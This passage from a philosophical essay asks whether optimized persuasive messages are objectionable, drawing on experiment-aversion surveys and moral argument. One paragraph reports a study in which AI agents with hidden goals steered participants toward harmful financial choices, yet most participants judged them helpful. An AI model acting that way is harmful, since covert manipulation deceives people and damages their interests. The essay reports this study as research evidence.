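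They didn't reanalyse the hospital scenario or another about a doctor comparing drugs, because they thought the descriptions of the experiments introduced other problems. For example, only the participants who read about the hospital experiment learned that the director knew of two ways to prevent deadly infections and was withholding one from each patient.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment side by side. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the participants' own least-preferred policies. In the fifth, about self-driving cars, it scored higher. Overall, 24 percent objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But while 44 percent ranked the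 experiment worst of the three options, 37 percent ranked it best.

Mazar and colleagues concluded from seven replications that experiment aversion is neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the one direct replication reproduced the aversion perfectly, and that the other six changed the original scenarios in several ways.

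These scenarios concern policies and treatments, but people might feel the same about tests of messages. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* makes this connection. Health campaigns can test versions of a message on social media users who haven't consented and rarely know about the test. The risk is usually minimal, according to the overview, but researchers who test manipulative or deceptive strategies may do better to use their own website, where they can ask for consent or explain the test afterwards.

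Even a strong and general dislike of tests wouldn't show that people condemn the message a test selects. Participants judged the decision to run an experiment, in which different people receive different things, whereas the tenant gets her note after the testing is over. In one version of the hospital scenario, the director promises to treat every patient in whichever way turns out to have the highest survival rate, but nobody rated that later stage by itself. The closest match to the insurance example would compare a hospital that uses badges because they did best in a test with one that uses them because the director likes them. Probably few people would prefer the second hospital.

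What a test measures also matters. A director who counts survivors is looking for what is best for patients, but a service that counts sign-ups may not be looking for what is best for tenants. If people disliked the second kind of test more than the first, they would be objecting to the measure, not to testing itself.

### Popular judgments and moral argument

Suppose a survey found that 80 percent of people thought it wrong to send the selected message. Some might suspect that the message has a hidden flaw, even though the example rules one out. Others might be thinking of the tenants who received worse versions during the tests, or might dislike the service. None of these reasons would count against the modest version of the objection, which says only that optimization is not enough to condemn a message.

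People's reasons can also be inconsistent. Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' comments from four studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that the people affected had not consented or been notified. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent. If missing consent is a good objection to trying each of two policies on half the patients, it should also count against imposing one policy on every patient.

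Approval can be just as unreliable. In the financial problems that Sabour and colleagues used, both agents steered participants towards harmful options. Yet 87 percent of participants said the agent with only a hidden goal was helpful, and 79 percent said the same of the agent that also had strategies. A service couldn't defend its letters merely by pointing out that its tenants liked them.

Moral philosophers rely on judgments about cases, such as Scanlon's judgment that a hospital may not withhold a drug from one patient so that it can use his organs for five others. But Scanlon then looked for a principle to explain that judgment, and a critic of the selected message has to do the same. A judgment deserves less weight if it changes with irrelevant details of the description, or if people abandon it when they see the alternatives side by side.

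Surveys are more useful for finding out what readers expect. Whether a housing service is exploiting a mistake depends partly on what its tenants believe about its letters, and researchers can ask them. A service that sends its winning note to everyone without explanation is relying on a false belief if most tenants assume an adviser has considered whether each letter suits them, but probably not if most assume the letters are advertisements.
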